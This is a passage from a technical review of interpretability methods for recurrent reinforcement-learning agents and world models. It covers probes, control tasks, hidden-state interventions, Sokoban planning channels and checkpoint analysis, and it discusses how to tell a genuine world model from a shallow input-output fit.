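Simmons-Edler and colleagues analyzed 7,978 choices of which patch to revisit. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. They also avoided patches where they had met predators, though this effect was weaker. This suggests that the agents remember something about each patch, but the analysis did not account for distance. An agent is usually closer to places it visited recently, so part of the preference for recent patches may be a preference for near ones.

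The researchers also trained linear decoders to estimate the agent's position, relative to its starting point, from a single hidden state. The decoders could estimate its position 50 to 100 steps in the past and future more accurately than a baseline built from the agent's average displacement.

But the main agents had an extra training loss that trained them to output their own position. When the researchers removed it, the decoders did no better than chance, so reward alone had not produced a position estimate that a linear decoder could recover. Yet such an estimate was evidently useful, because agents without the extra loss did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Unlike a loss for predicting observations, this loss trained the agent directly on the correct value of the hidden variable.

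Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the agents' behavior as "planning-like", citing the direct return trips, the choice among patches by several criteria, and the decoding of future positions. None of these requires an agent to compare possible futures before it acts. Even without a plan, an agent's current position gives some indication of where it will go next, because an agent near the edge of the arena can only move inward and these agents regularly returned to their starting point. The researchers did not alter the hidden state to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

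The agents' behavior changed abruptly at about 20,000 training iterations. Before that, they mostly waited near their starting point. Afterward they traveled farther, balanced food and water better, and made more tools. The reward curve showed only part of this change. The baseline settings schedule pruning of most of the network's weights at iteration 20,000, which may partly explain the timing.

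### How the training environment changes the representation

The previous studies compare a trained agent mainly with an untrained one. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) instead changed one feature of the environment and followed the agents through 36 checkpoints. Their agent looks for an invisible goal at the end of a corridor. A pink wall blocks a shortcut into the corridor, but in each episode it is absent with probability p. The agent senses the distance and color of the walls along twelve sight lines. Its network has a 64-unit GRU layer and learns through PPO, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

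All the agents quickly learned the long way round. Those with p of at least 0.3 ended up taking an open shortcut nearly every time, while those with p = 0.1 took it about half the time.

Three kinds of information developed on different schedules. Early in training, as the agents learned the long route, individual units came to respond consistently to particular places. This code then stopped improving. Much of it may not need memory, because the maze never changes and the distances to the walls often reveal where the agent is.

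Sensitivity to the pink wall instead dipped early in training, and it dipped less in agents that saw the wall more often. Later, the agents that saw the wall less often became the most sensitive to it. These agents had learned to use the shortcut. Sensitivity in the end depended on whether the wall affected the agent's decisions, much as reward training favored relevant hidden variables in the experiments by Lambrechts and colleagues.

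The third kind of information was about the agent's route. As training went on, the pattern of activity across the layer before the agent entered the corridor differed more and more between episodes in which it would take the shortcut and those in which it would go the long way. In agents with p = 0.8, this difference kept growing after performance had leveled off.

A change in behavior alone could cause this, since a more skilled agent sees different things on its way. Liu and Borisyuk therefore recorded the actions of one agent and replayed them to all the others at every checkpoint. The separation still grew with training, while the differences between values of p shrank or disappeared. This control shows that the networks themselves had changed. But it also weakens the idea that the activity represents a plan, because another agent chose the actions. In this test, the networks may have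 learned to distinguish the headings and views that lead to each route.

### Hiding observations at random

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, varied how often the agent could see, whereas Liu and Borisyuk varied how often a route was open. In their method, observational dropout, the agent receives the real observation only at some time steps. At the others, a trainable module supplies a substitute. No loss compares the substitute with the missing observation, so the module learns only from its effect on reward.

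In the task of bringing a moving mass to rest, an agent that sees the position 10% of the time would wait ten steps on average between observations. If its module only repeated the last position, the agent would be acting on old information. It could act almost as if it saw every step if the module used the mass's velocity to update the position and adjusted the velocity for each force. Reward therefore favors a module that predicts how the world changes, which isn't needed to remember a fixed floor plan.

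Freeman and colleagues found that a world model emerged in this way and helped the agent learn important skills. But reward favors any model output that leads to good actions, accurate or not. The model could be wrong about everything the agent ignores, and some of its errors about what the agent does use could even help. The researchers also built a separate module for the model, so the experiment shows that prediction can arise without a prediction loss, but not that an ordinary recurrent network would form such a module on its own.

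### Sokoban, where nothing is hidden

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent sees the whole state of the board at every step, so it doesn't need to remember past observations, but it may need more computation than it can do in a single step.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent agent trained on reward alone. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and updates them three times before each move.

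Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board itself. When the agent was made to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan became more accurate with each update. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

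To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
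|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns had very uneven effects, and some often diverted the agent. The probe patterns were much more reliable. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probe patterns also changed the rest of the decoded plan, which suggests that the network replanned around the alteration.

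Bush and colleagues also tested checkpoints from every million steps of the first 50 million steps of training. They measured how well the probes could read the plan at each checkpoint, and how many extra levels the agent solved if it first waited for five steps. The two were strongly correlated, and waiting helped reliably only once the plan was fairly easy to read. Many things improve together during training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. But it shows roughly when the plan appeared and links the plan to an ability one would expect from planning.

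Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that training encourages the agent to sometimes walk in circles at the start of a level, which seems to serve as extra computing time because the network gets more updates before it has to commit to a course of action.

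Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Each layer has 32 numbers per square, and a channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board. Many channels, called path channels, stand for a direction, so high activity in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. Researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe.

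The network starts a path at each box and each target. Its recurrent weights then extend the path from a box to the next square in the direction of the push, and from a target back to the square before it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which the same weights pass back along the path until a bad route disappears. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that cause this suppression in one level, both routes stayed active.

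To test whether the agent relied on the stored plan, they erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not mainly due to the number of channels. The agent therefore depends heavily on its hidden state even though it can see the whole board. The hidden state carries forward a partly finished plan, which a network with enough updates per move could in principle recompute from the board.

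Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights that extend a path also encode where a box will be after a push, which they describe as some components of a transition model. This is more direct evidence than decoding a future position, because they found the rule in the weights and could change its effects. By making these weights 1.4 times as strong, they enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different starting points.

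They also consider the agent an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Its internal evaluation of routes differs from the reward in a harmless way. The agent loses 0.1 reward with each step, but its path channels do not record a route's length. It still tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner.

The design of the network may have made this form of planning easier to learn. Each layer is laid out on the same grid as the board, and its connections link neighboring squares, so the network can easily extend a path by one square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture and in an agent with the original architecture that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

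## Telling a world model from a shallow input-output fit

In the Sokoban work, researchers found the weights that extend a plan and changed what they did. Most claims that a network has a world model rest on less, usually on a probe that reads a hidden variable accurately. An accurate probe has at least five less interesting explanations:

| Rival explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
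| The latest observation gives the variable | The distances to the walls fix an agent's position | Fit the same probe to the observation |
| Elapsed time gives it | An agent always walks the same corridor at the same speed, so step 40 means square 40 | Compare histories of equal length |
| An untrained network contains it too | Random recurrent weights keep a fading record of the inputs | Fit the same probe to an untrained network |
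| The probe computes it | The network stores a list of sounds and the probe adds them up | Use simpler probes and control tasks |
| The network contains it but ignores it | An agent keeps a count but acts on the last sound | Change the stored value and watch the agent |

### Scoring 87% with only the last sound

In a version of the listening task, the agent hears exactly three sounds and must then open a door. An experimenter could train a probe on the hidden state after the third sound to read which side most of the sounds came from.

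Suppose the network stores only the last sound. All three sounds agree 61.75% of the time. Otherwise one of them is the odd one out, and in a third of those cases it is the last. The last sound therefore gives the majority side in

$$0.6175+\tfrac23\times 0.3825\approx 0.87$$

of all histories. The probe seems to have found an estimate of the tiger's location, but the network has no memory at all. If the sounds were right 95% of the time, the same probe would score 95%.

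The next test of the probe uses equal numbers of four histories: left-right-left paired with right-right-left, and their mirror images, right-left-right paired with left-left-right. The histories in each pair have the same length and the same last two sounds, but the first sound reverses the best choice. A probe that can read only the last sound scores exactly 50% on them.

The experimenter can also swap the hidden states within a pair just before the agent chooses, and see whether it opens the other door. In the table below, the first row follows from the calculation above. The other rows use made-up figures to show how the tests can give different results.

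| Network | Probe, all histories | Probe, matched histories | Agent changes doors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores only the last sound | 87% | 50% | 0% |
| Untrained, with random weights | 95% | 82% | – |
| Stores the count but acts on the last sound | 99% | 97% | 3% |
| Stores the count and acts on it | 99% | 97% | 94% |

Matching the histories identifies the network without memory, but only the swap distinguishes the last two rows. A score of 97% on matched histories should be compared with the untrained network's 82%, rather than with chance.

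### What the input and an untrained network already provide

Li and colleagues define a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the network's input. This rules out more than one might expect because, for example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of which capital belongs to which country.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames with a diffusion model. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both models, but also from the raw pixels.

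The ball's horizontal position looked more promising. The probes had an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, compared with −1.31 for raw pixels and −1.21 for a model with random weights. An R² below zero is worse than always guessing the average, which suggests that the baseline probes overfitted. Better regularization might have closed some of the gap. IRIS's single-frame encoder had already reached 0.83, and the transformer, which combines frames, added only 0.02. These probes therefore mostly measured how well the model encodes the ball's visible position. The ball's velocity would be a better target, because a single frame doesn't show it.

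An untrained network can be a stronger baseline than the raw input. For example, random networks passed two of Hennig and colleagues' three tests for beliefs. But if a trained network does no better than an untrained one, that doesn't prove that training achieved nothing, because the trained agent may use information that random weights would also have preserved.

### What the probe adds

A powerful enough probe can compute a variable that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk for probes that read parts of speech from a language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn these labels only by memorizing them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy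 on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the other. The language model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because individual words were easier to identify from the first layer.

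Reviews such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still present control tasks as a baseline for probes, but these tasks can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that they assume the network's activations contain nothing that helps predict the random labels. If the activations identify each word, even a weak probe can learn random labels assigned to words. The same would happen with an agent whose hidden state records exactly which observations it has received.

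For a recurrent agent, the most useful control tasks attach random labels to whatever a shallow explanation would rely on, such as elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled version, so they were using more than position. For a navigating agent, shuffling labels among states at the same time step would test whether a probe relies only on elapsed time.

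*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026), a study of object memory, shows how much the choice of probe can matter. It tests FloWM, a world model that receives frames from a moving camera in a room where colored blocks slide around. FloWM stores its past observations in a grid of cells centered on the agent. After 70 frames, it must predict the next 70 steps with only the agent's actions as further input.

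McMillen and Yilmaz used two probes. The small one applies a linear map with 1,282 parameters to each cell. The large one takes the whole grid as input and has about 7 million parameters for each block color, more than half as many as FloWM itself. Both detected about 96% of the blocks within the camera's field of view. Outside it, the small probe detected 66% and the large one 89%. The extra 23 points come from neighboring cells or from nonlinear combinations of features. Because the probes differ in both reach and size, the comparison doesn't show whether FloWM spreads a block's position over several cells or the large probe computes it.

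With the large probe, FloWM also scored about 8 points higher on blocks in the field of view than on blocks outside it, even though it received no frames at this stage. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute this gap to FloWM writing its own predicted frames back into the grid. They recommend testing memory on objects that are out of view.

### Decoding uncertainty

A network could store the most likely side without storing how likely it is. The best guess is "left" after hearing either left-right-left or left-left-left, but the belief in "left" is 0.85 after the first and 0.995 after the second. An experimenter can compare only histories with the same best guess and test whether a probe can still read the belief. The histories should have equal length, because an agent usually becomes more certain as it hears more sounds, and a probe could read the number of sounds instead. To test whether the agent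 uses the difference, the experimenter could let it hear another sound in exchange for a loss of reward, chosen so that listening is worthwhile at 0.85 but not at 0.995.

In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) looked for a related signal in small recurrent world models trained on simulated control tasks. Aadithiyan trained a linear probe to detect when an observation surprised the world model more than usual. On the cartpole task, a fading count of recent surprises explained 80% of the variance in the probe's output, while the current surprise explained 52%.

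To rule out current surprise as an explanation, Aadithiyan compared groups of states that matched on current surprise but differed about ninefold in how badly the model reconstructed its observation. On cartpole, the probe separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. But the test held cleanly on only one of three tasks, and on pendulum the score fell to between 0.32 and 0.40, so the probe tended to rank the groups in the wrong order. A record of past errors also differs from a belief about a hidden variable, because an agent can be very unsure where the tiger is without having made any errors.

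### Separating and merging histories

The matched pairs in the three-sound task test whether a network separates histories that call for different actions. A second test is whether it treats histories alike when the difference between them doesn't matter. Left-left-right, left-right-left and right-left-left all lead to a belief of 0.85, so the agent should behave the same way after each, whatever it hears next. A network needs to pass both tests, because one that ignores its input would pass the second, and one that stores a separate entry for every history would pass the first.

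Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned these requirements into tests for sequence models. They assumed the true world has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences reach the same state, then exactly the same continuations must be legal after both. If the sequences reach different states, at least one continuation must be legal after one but not the other.

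That continuation may be long, so a model that knows nothing about the world can pass a test that checks only the next step. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, but its next move is certain to be legal in more than 99% of states, because no column is full in those states.

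In their main experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips between intersections in Manhattan. They varied how the trips were made:

| Training trips | Next turn is legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Same-state pairs merged | Separating continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
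| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

A probe could nearly always read the current location from the network trained on random walks, yet the network failed the merging test on half of the pairs of sequences that led to the same place and had the same destination. The test is strict, since a pair fails if the network gives even one continuation enough probability after one sequence but not after the other. A map drawn from the network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations. A map drawn from correct directions, randomly corrupted at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

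The tests need changes for a recurrent agent. In a noisy environment, almost any series of observations is possible, so an experimenter would have to compare probabilities rather than check which sequences are legal. The experimenter can play the same additional sounds to an agent after two different histories and compare its action probabilities at each step. For example, the best door is the same after left-right-left and left-left-left. After two more sounds from the right, the first history favors "right" and the second still favors "left". An agent that treats the two histories as the same can therefore choose the best door until the second extra sound.

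### What a network assumes when it learns something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second test, which looks at how a trained network adapts. The researchers fine-tune the network on a few inputs whose labels depend only on the true state, and repeat this with many random sets of labels. If the network has organized its knowledge around the state, it should give the same label to new inputs that share a state, and often different labels to inputs that don't.

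They applied this to recurrent networks trained to predict moves either along a line of five positions or in the board game Othello. The scores below run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

| Network and task | Same state treated alike: untrained → trained | Different states told apart: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, line | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
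| LSTM, line | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
| Simple recurrent network, Othello | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |

For the line, training made the networks better both at treating identical states alike and at telling different ones apart. In Othello, it made them more likely to treat identical boards alike, but also more likely to confuse different ones. They tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right set of legal moves.

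Researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it predicted with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a model that had direct access to masses, positions and velocities.

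For the listening agent, an experimenter could give each lead an arbitrary label, fine-tune the network on a few histories, and test it on other histories with the same leads. Good test performance would show that the count is easy to reuse. Poor performance is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning changes the network. Even if an agent used its count perfectly to choose doors, it could be hard to train the network to connect the count to a new output.

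### Changing the hidden state

Interventions can test whether a network uses a variable that it stores. The swap in the three-sound task replaces the whole hidden state, so it carries over every difference between the two histories. As a control, the experimenter can swap in the state from a history with the same count in a different order, such as left-right-left for right-left-left. This should leave the choice unchanged. To test the count more specifically, the experimenter can change the hidden state only along the direction that the probe reads, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

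For recurrent networks, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds the requirement that a change produce the right later behavior as well as the right immediate output. Suppose an experimenter changes the listening agent's lead from one on the left to one on the right. If the agent then hears another sound from the right, it should act as if it had a lead of two on that side. The paper also compares each intervention with no change, a random change and a change toward the wrong target.

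Two of the studies above fall short of this standard. In one, Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed its predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. But a large enough shift in almost any direction could change the predictions, and Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

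Aadithiyan compared removing the surprise direction from the hidden state with removing each of 50 random directions. Removing the surprise direction lowered the probe's score the most, and substituting values from other real states had a similar effect. This drop is nearly guaranteed, because the probe's score is calculated from that direction. The effect persisted over later steps, so the network carries the signal forward. But the network's next-step prediction error did not clearly change in any of five training runs, so the evidence that it uses the signal for anything is weak.

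Even a clean intervention gives evidence only about the variable it changes. *Compact but Moving* (2026) warns that a small set of directions that control a network's behavior may not contain everything the network needs to predict the future, and that their next values may depend on the rest of the hidden state. Researchers have to test both possibilities separately.

### New goals and changed rules

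None of these tests shows that an agent can compare the effects of actions before taking them. To test this, an experimenter can offer the agent bets on future observations or give it a new goal that requires different information about the same world. The five-position counter passes every test in the three-sound task but fails when the goal is to leave the tiger behind the left door.

Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network has learned how its world works. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), a learned world model predicted the next bit correctly 90.5% of the time but scored only 0.24 out of 1 at identifying what causes what. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes testing with changed actions, changed hidden states and delayed effects, including some that never appeared in training. A network that has learned only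 which continuations are common should do much worse on these tests.

A small change of task can expose a shallow fit, as it did in the taxi networks. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of turns with random legal detours, the network trained on shortest paths completed 69% of trips legally, down from 99%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% when half the turns were detours.

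Changing the rules of the world is a harder test, and failures need careful interpretation. McMillen and Yilmaz let the blocks move diagonally or at double speed. FloWM's design includes only five velocities: standing still and moving one cell per step in each of four directions. It found 73% of the out-of-view blocks with those velocities, but 4% of the diagonal ones before fine-tuning on the new motion and 11% after.

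For comparison, they used a conventional tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers, with the simulator supplying nearly exact measurements. It found 93% of the diagonal blocks but only 5% of the fast ones. After the researchers added a speed to its list, it found 94% of the fast ones. The tracker contains a model of how blocks move, but it still failed on motion outside its range. Similarly, if the tiger begins to change doors, a listening agent can't be expected to know this at once. Its failure would show how far its model extends, and how quickly it adapts would show whether it can revise that model.

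### Memory that an agent uses badly

An agent can also remember something, use it, and be worse off. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten simple video games, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version with the same underlying rules. This lets them split an agent's return into parts:

$$R_{\text{partial}} = R_{\text{full, no memory}} + \text{Memory Bias} - \text{Observability Gap}.$$

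The Memory Bias is the change in return from adding memory to an agent that can see everything and so doesn't need it. The Observability Gap is how much return the agent with memory loses when it can no longer see everything.

They trained agents with seven kinds of memory. Two of them, a Gated Delta Net and a simplified GRU, had almost the same average return on the partially observable games, 0.469 and 0.471. But the Gated Delta Net's gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias 0.091 more negative. It was better at making up for missing information, but some other difficulty, possibly in training, offset this advantage. Someone comparing only the returns would have judged the two memories equally good.

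Wang and colleagues also measured which past observations influence an agent's value estimates. Their "recall density" is based on how much a small change to each observation would alter the estimates at the end of a trajectory, as a share of the total for all observations. In the fully observable games, only the current observation matters for the best achievable return. Yet observations from the first two thirds of the trajectory substantially influenced the final estimates with every kind of memory and in every game. They call this "value smearing".

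As a result, adding noise to a single past frame or shuffling the first few frames could change an agent's choices much later. Wang and colleagues suggest that smearing is one cause of the negative Memory Bias, but say that proving this would need further work. Because an intervention can change behavior when the agent relies on irrelevant history, the change is evidence of a world model only if it matches what the hidden variable predicts.

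### Environment, agent or both

A hidden state may also model something other than the environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations for any series of actions. A model of the agent predicts its actions for any series of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that actually occur when the two interact. Each kind groups histories differently, so a network can model one very well without modelling the others. For instance, a probe that predicts where an agent will go may be picking up the agent's habits.

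The three models can also differ greatly in size. In one example, the environment has a hidden bit, which the agent can hold fixed or reset at random. Each observation is a noisy reading of the bit. An agent that held the bit forever could keep collecting evidence about it, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But this agent never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it, so the joint model needs only five states. A model of the environment limited to actions the agent actually takes needs those five plus one for everything outside that range.

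The same goes for the five-position counter in the listening task. It tracks the belief exactly for an agent that always opens a door at a lead of two, but it will look like a crude approximation if an experimenter tests it on ten sounds in a row.

The best reply to the strictest tests is that an agent may have a partial model that is good enough for its tasks, and comparing it with a complete model makes it look worse than it is. For example, the taxi network trained on random walks handled detours well even though it merged only half of the pairs it should have.

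The reply can be too permissive, however, because the network that stores only the last sound also has, in a sense, a partial model of the tiger's location and acts on it. To keep the claim testable, researchers should specify the variables, the range of situations and what the agent uses the model for before they run the tests. If a listening agent passes the matched-history and swap tests, a fair conclusion might be that, while the tiger stays put, the agent tracks which side leads and by how much, up to a lead of two, and uses this to decide when to open a door. Those tests don't show whether it can also predict what would follow from opening a door.

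## Following a representation through a training run

Running the same tests on checkpoints from throughout training can show when a listening agent began to count the sounds, and whether it could count before it played well. This order helps explain a plateau in reward. If the agent encodes the count long before its reward improves, it has formed a memory but hasn't yet learned to use it.

### Checkpoints, seeds and onsets

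The important change may happen in a tiny part of training. In the ghost experiments, for example, half the improvement came in the last few percent of training time. Checkpoints therefore need to be dense around any sudden change in the loss or reward, but nobody knows in advance when one will happen. With a small network, one can save everything. A GRU with 32 units has about 4,000 weights, so 10,000 checkpoints take up about 160 megabytes. With a larger network, one can save the state of the optimizer and the random-number generator at widely spaced checkpoints, then rerun the interesting stretch and save more often.

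Repeating the run with different random seeds shows which events happen reliably, but averaging the runs can hide sudden ones. If each of 20 agents' rewards jumps over ten updates, and the jumps are spread evenly between updates 1,000 and 3,000, the average reward rises smoothly for about 2,000 updates. It is better to examine each run separately, or to line the runs up at the jump before averaging.

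Most of the measurements on the listening agent can use two histories that end in the same three sounds. After right-left-right-right, the agent has heard two more sounds from the right than from the left, so it should open the left door. After left-left-right-right, the counts are equal, so it should listen again.

| Curve | Measurement at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Behavior | How much likelier the agent is to open the left door after the first history than after the second |
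| Decodability | How accurately a probe reads the lead from the hidden state, on held-out histories |
| Causal use | How much the agent's choice changes when the experimenter alters the hidden state only along the probe's direction |
| Dynamics | How many steps a difference in the first sound survives when all later sounds are the same |

Swapping the whole hidden state between the two histories would give no information beyond the behavior curve. The agent's choice depends on the past only through that state, so a full swap always produces the other history's choice.

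The onset of all four curves should be defined by the same rule. One reasonable rule is to compute the measurement on 20 untrained networks and take the highest value as a baseline. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the trained network's value exceeds this baseline and stays above it for the next five checkpoints. The true onset lies between that checkpoint and the one before. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language models, similarly describes its onsets as limited by the spacing of the checkpoints. If the intervals for two curves overlap, the order of their onsets is unknown.

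Applying the same onset rule to two scores can still give a false order if one score is noisier. Suppose both scores start rising together, by one point every 100 updates. If noise puts one baseline 5 points above the starting value and the other 15 points above it, the measured onsets will be 1,000 updates apart. Reporting when each curve reaches half its final rise helps to reveal this error.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied 21 checkpoints of an agent that plays the board game Hex. The agent was a version of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For each of nine patterns that matter in Hex, the researchers built one set of boards for a probe and another set on which the agent had to use or avoid the pattern. They compared the onset of improvement on the two sets, defined as the first 5% rise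 over the baseline. Behavior generally improved before the probes did.

They suggest that the search finds a pattern first and the network later learns it by imitating the search. An ordinary recurrent agent has no separate search, so if it behaves differently after two histories that end in the same observation, its hidden states must already differ. If the behavior curve rises before the decodability curve, then either the probe is missing something or the baselines aren't comparable.

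The causal curve also has a complication. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested checkpoints of a language model that had to recall which list item went with a given name. When the model was wrong, they pushed its activations toward the correct answer, toward the answer a probe had read from those activations, or in a random direction. The table gives the share of errors that each push corrected.

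| Training step | Push toward the correct answer | Push toward the probe's answer | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

By step 8,000 the model already responded to a push in the right direction, but the probe rarely identified that direction. An experimenter who chose the push using only the probe's answers would date the change much too late, and should instead use the true lead in the listening task if it is known. But as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, a response to a push doesn't show that the unaltered model uses the same direction.

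To follow the dynamics, one can track the eigenvalues of the combined agent-environment system, or the number of fixed points. In the linear networks that Bordelon and colleagues studied, one could track the single direction that grows in the recurrent weights. When it isn't clear what to look for, one can compare each checkpoint with the final network using a general similarity measure.

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) tested three such measures on networks that had practiced different numbers of the subtasks in a larger task. The more subtasks a network had practiced, the closer its dynamics should have been to those of a network trained on the full task. Only dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity moves as well as the path it takes, gave the expected order. Its distance scores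 stayed well above zero even for closely matched systems, so they are better for ranking checkpoints than for deciding whether two are the same.

### When the policy changes the data

In ordinary supervised training, the same examples can be used at every checkpoint, but an agent's examples depend on its actions and change as it learns. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares data from the beginning and end of training on Atari games. The share of states with a reward rose from 13.2% to 41.7% in Krull and fell from 4.2% to 2.9% in Frostbite. If a probe were tested on each agent's own games, the problem would therefore differ between checkpoints.

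This can make decodability rise even though the network's memory hasn't changed. Suppose a listening agent counts perfectly from the start, and training changes only its output layer. At first it opens a door after one sound, and a probe that reads the tiger's location at that moment can be right at most 85% of the time. Later the agent waits until one side leads by two sounds, and the same probe is right 97% of the time because the agent has gathered more evidence before acting.

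To separate the two causes, let A(k, j) be the probe's accuracy when the network from checkpoint k receives histories that the policy from checkpoint j collected. The total rise then splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{late},\text{late})-A(\text{early},\text{early})=\big[A(\text{late},\text{early})-A(\text{early},\text{early})\big]+\big[A(\text{late},\text{late})-A(\text{late},\text{early})\big].$$

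The first bracket measures the effect of changing only the network, and the second measures the effect of changing only the histories. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 0.12.

The practical solution is to replay a fixed set of histories through every checkpoint, feeding in the recorded observations and actions even when the network would have chosen different actions. Liu and Borisyuk's replay test worked this way, and the boards in the Hex study served the same purpose.

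The set of histories should include some from early, middle and late policies, and some that the experimenter constructs. Otherwise a checkpoint may score badly only because the histories are unlike any in its training so far. The score on the agent's own histories is still worth recording, because it shows what information the agent has when it acts.

Fixed histories are harder to use when the thing to decode depends on the policy. A Sokoban agent's future route, unlike the tiger's location, depends on which checkpoint is playing, so Bush and colleagues collected new games from each checkpoint and fitted new probes to them. Another option is to replay the same opening moves to every checkpoint and then let each one finish the game, which would show the route each checkpoint takes from a common starting point.

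### Refitting a probe or carrying it forward

A probe fitted at one checkpoint can fail at the next even if the network still holds the information, because training may have moved it to a different direction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of probes fitted to a model during training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Applying a linear map plus a constant to the later activations restored it in all nine cases. Fitting this map required no labels, only the two checkpoints' activations on the same inputs. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the change.

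The drift isn't always this large. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after their final stages of training and found that probes on the text the models were reading transferred with little loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha found an intermediate case in a language model during reinforcement learning. A probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when it was carried forward, but refitting the probe gave 0.792, so about half of the apparent loss came from a change in the representation's format.

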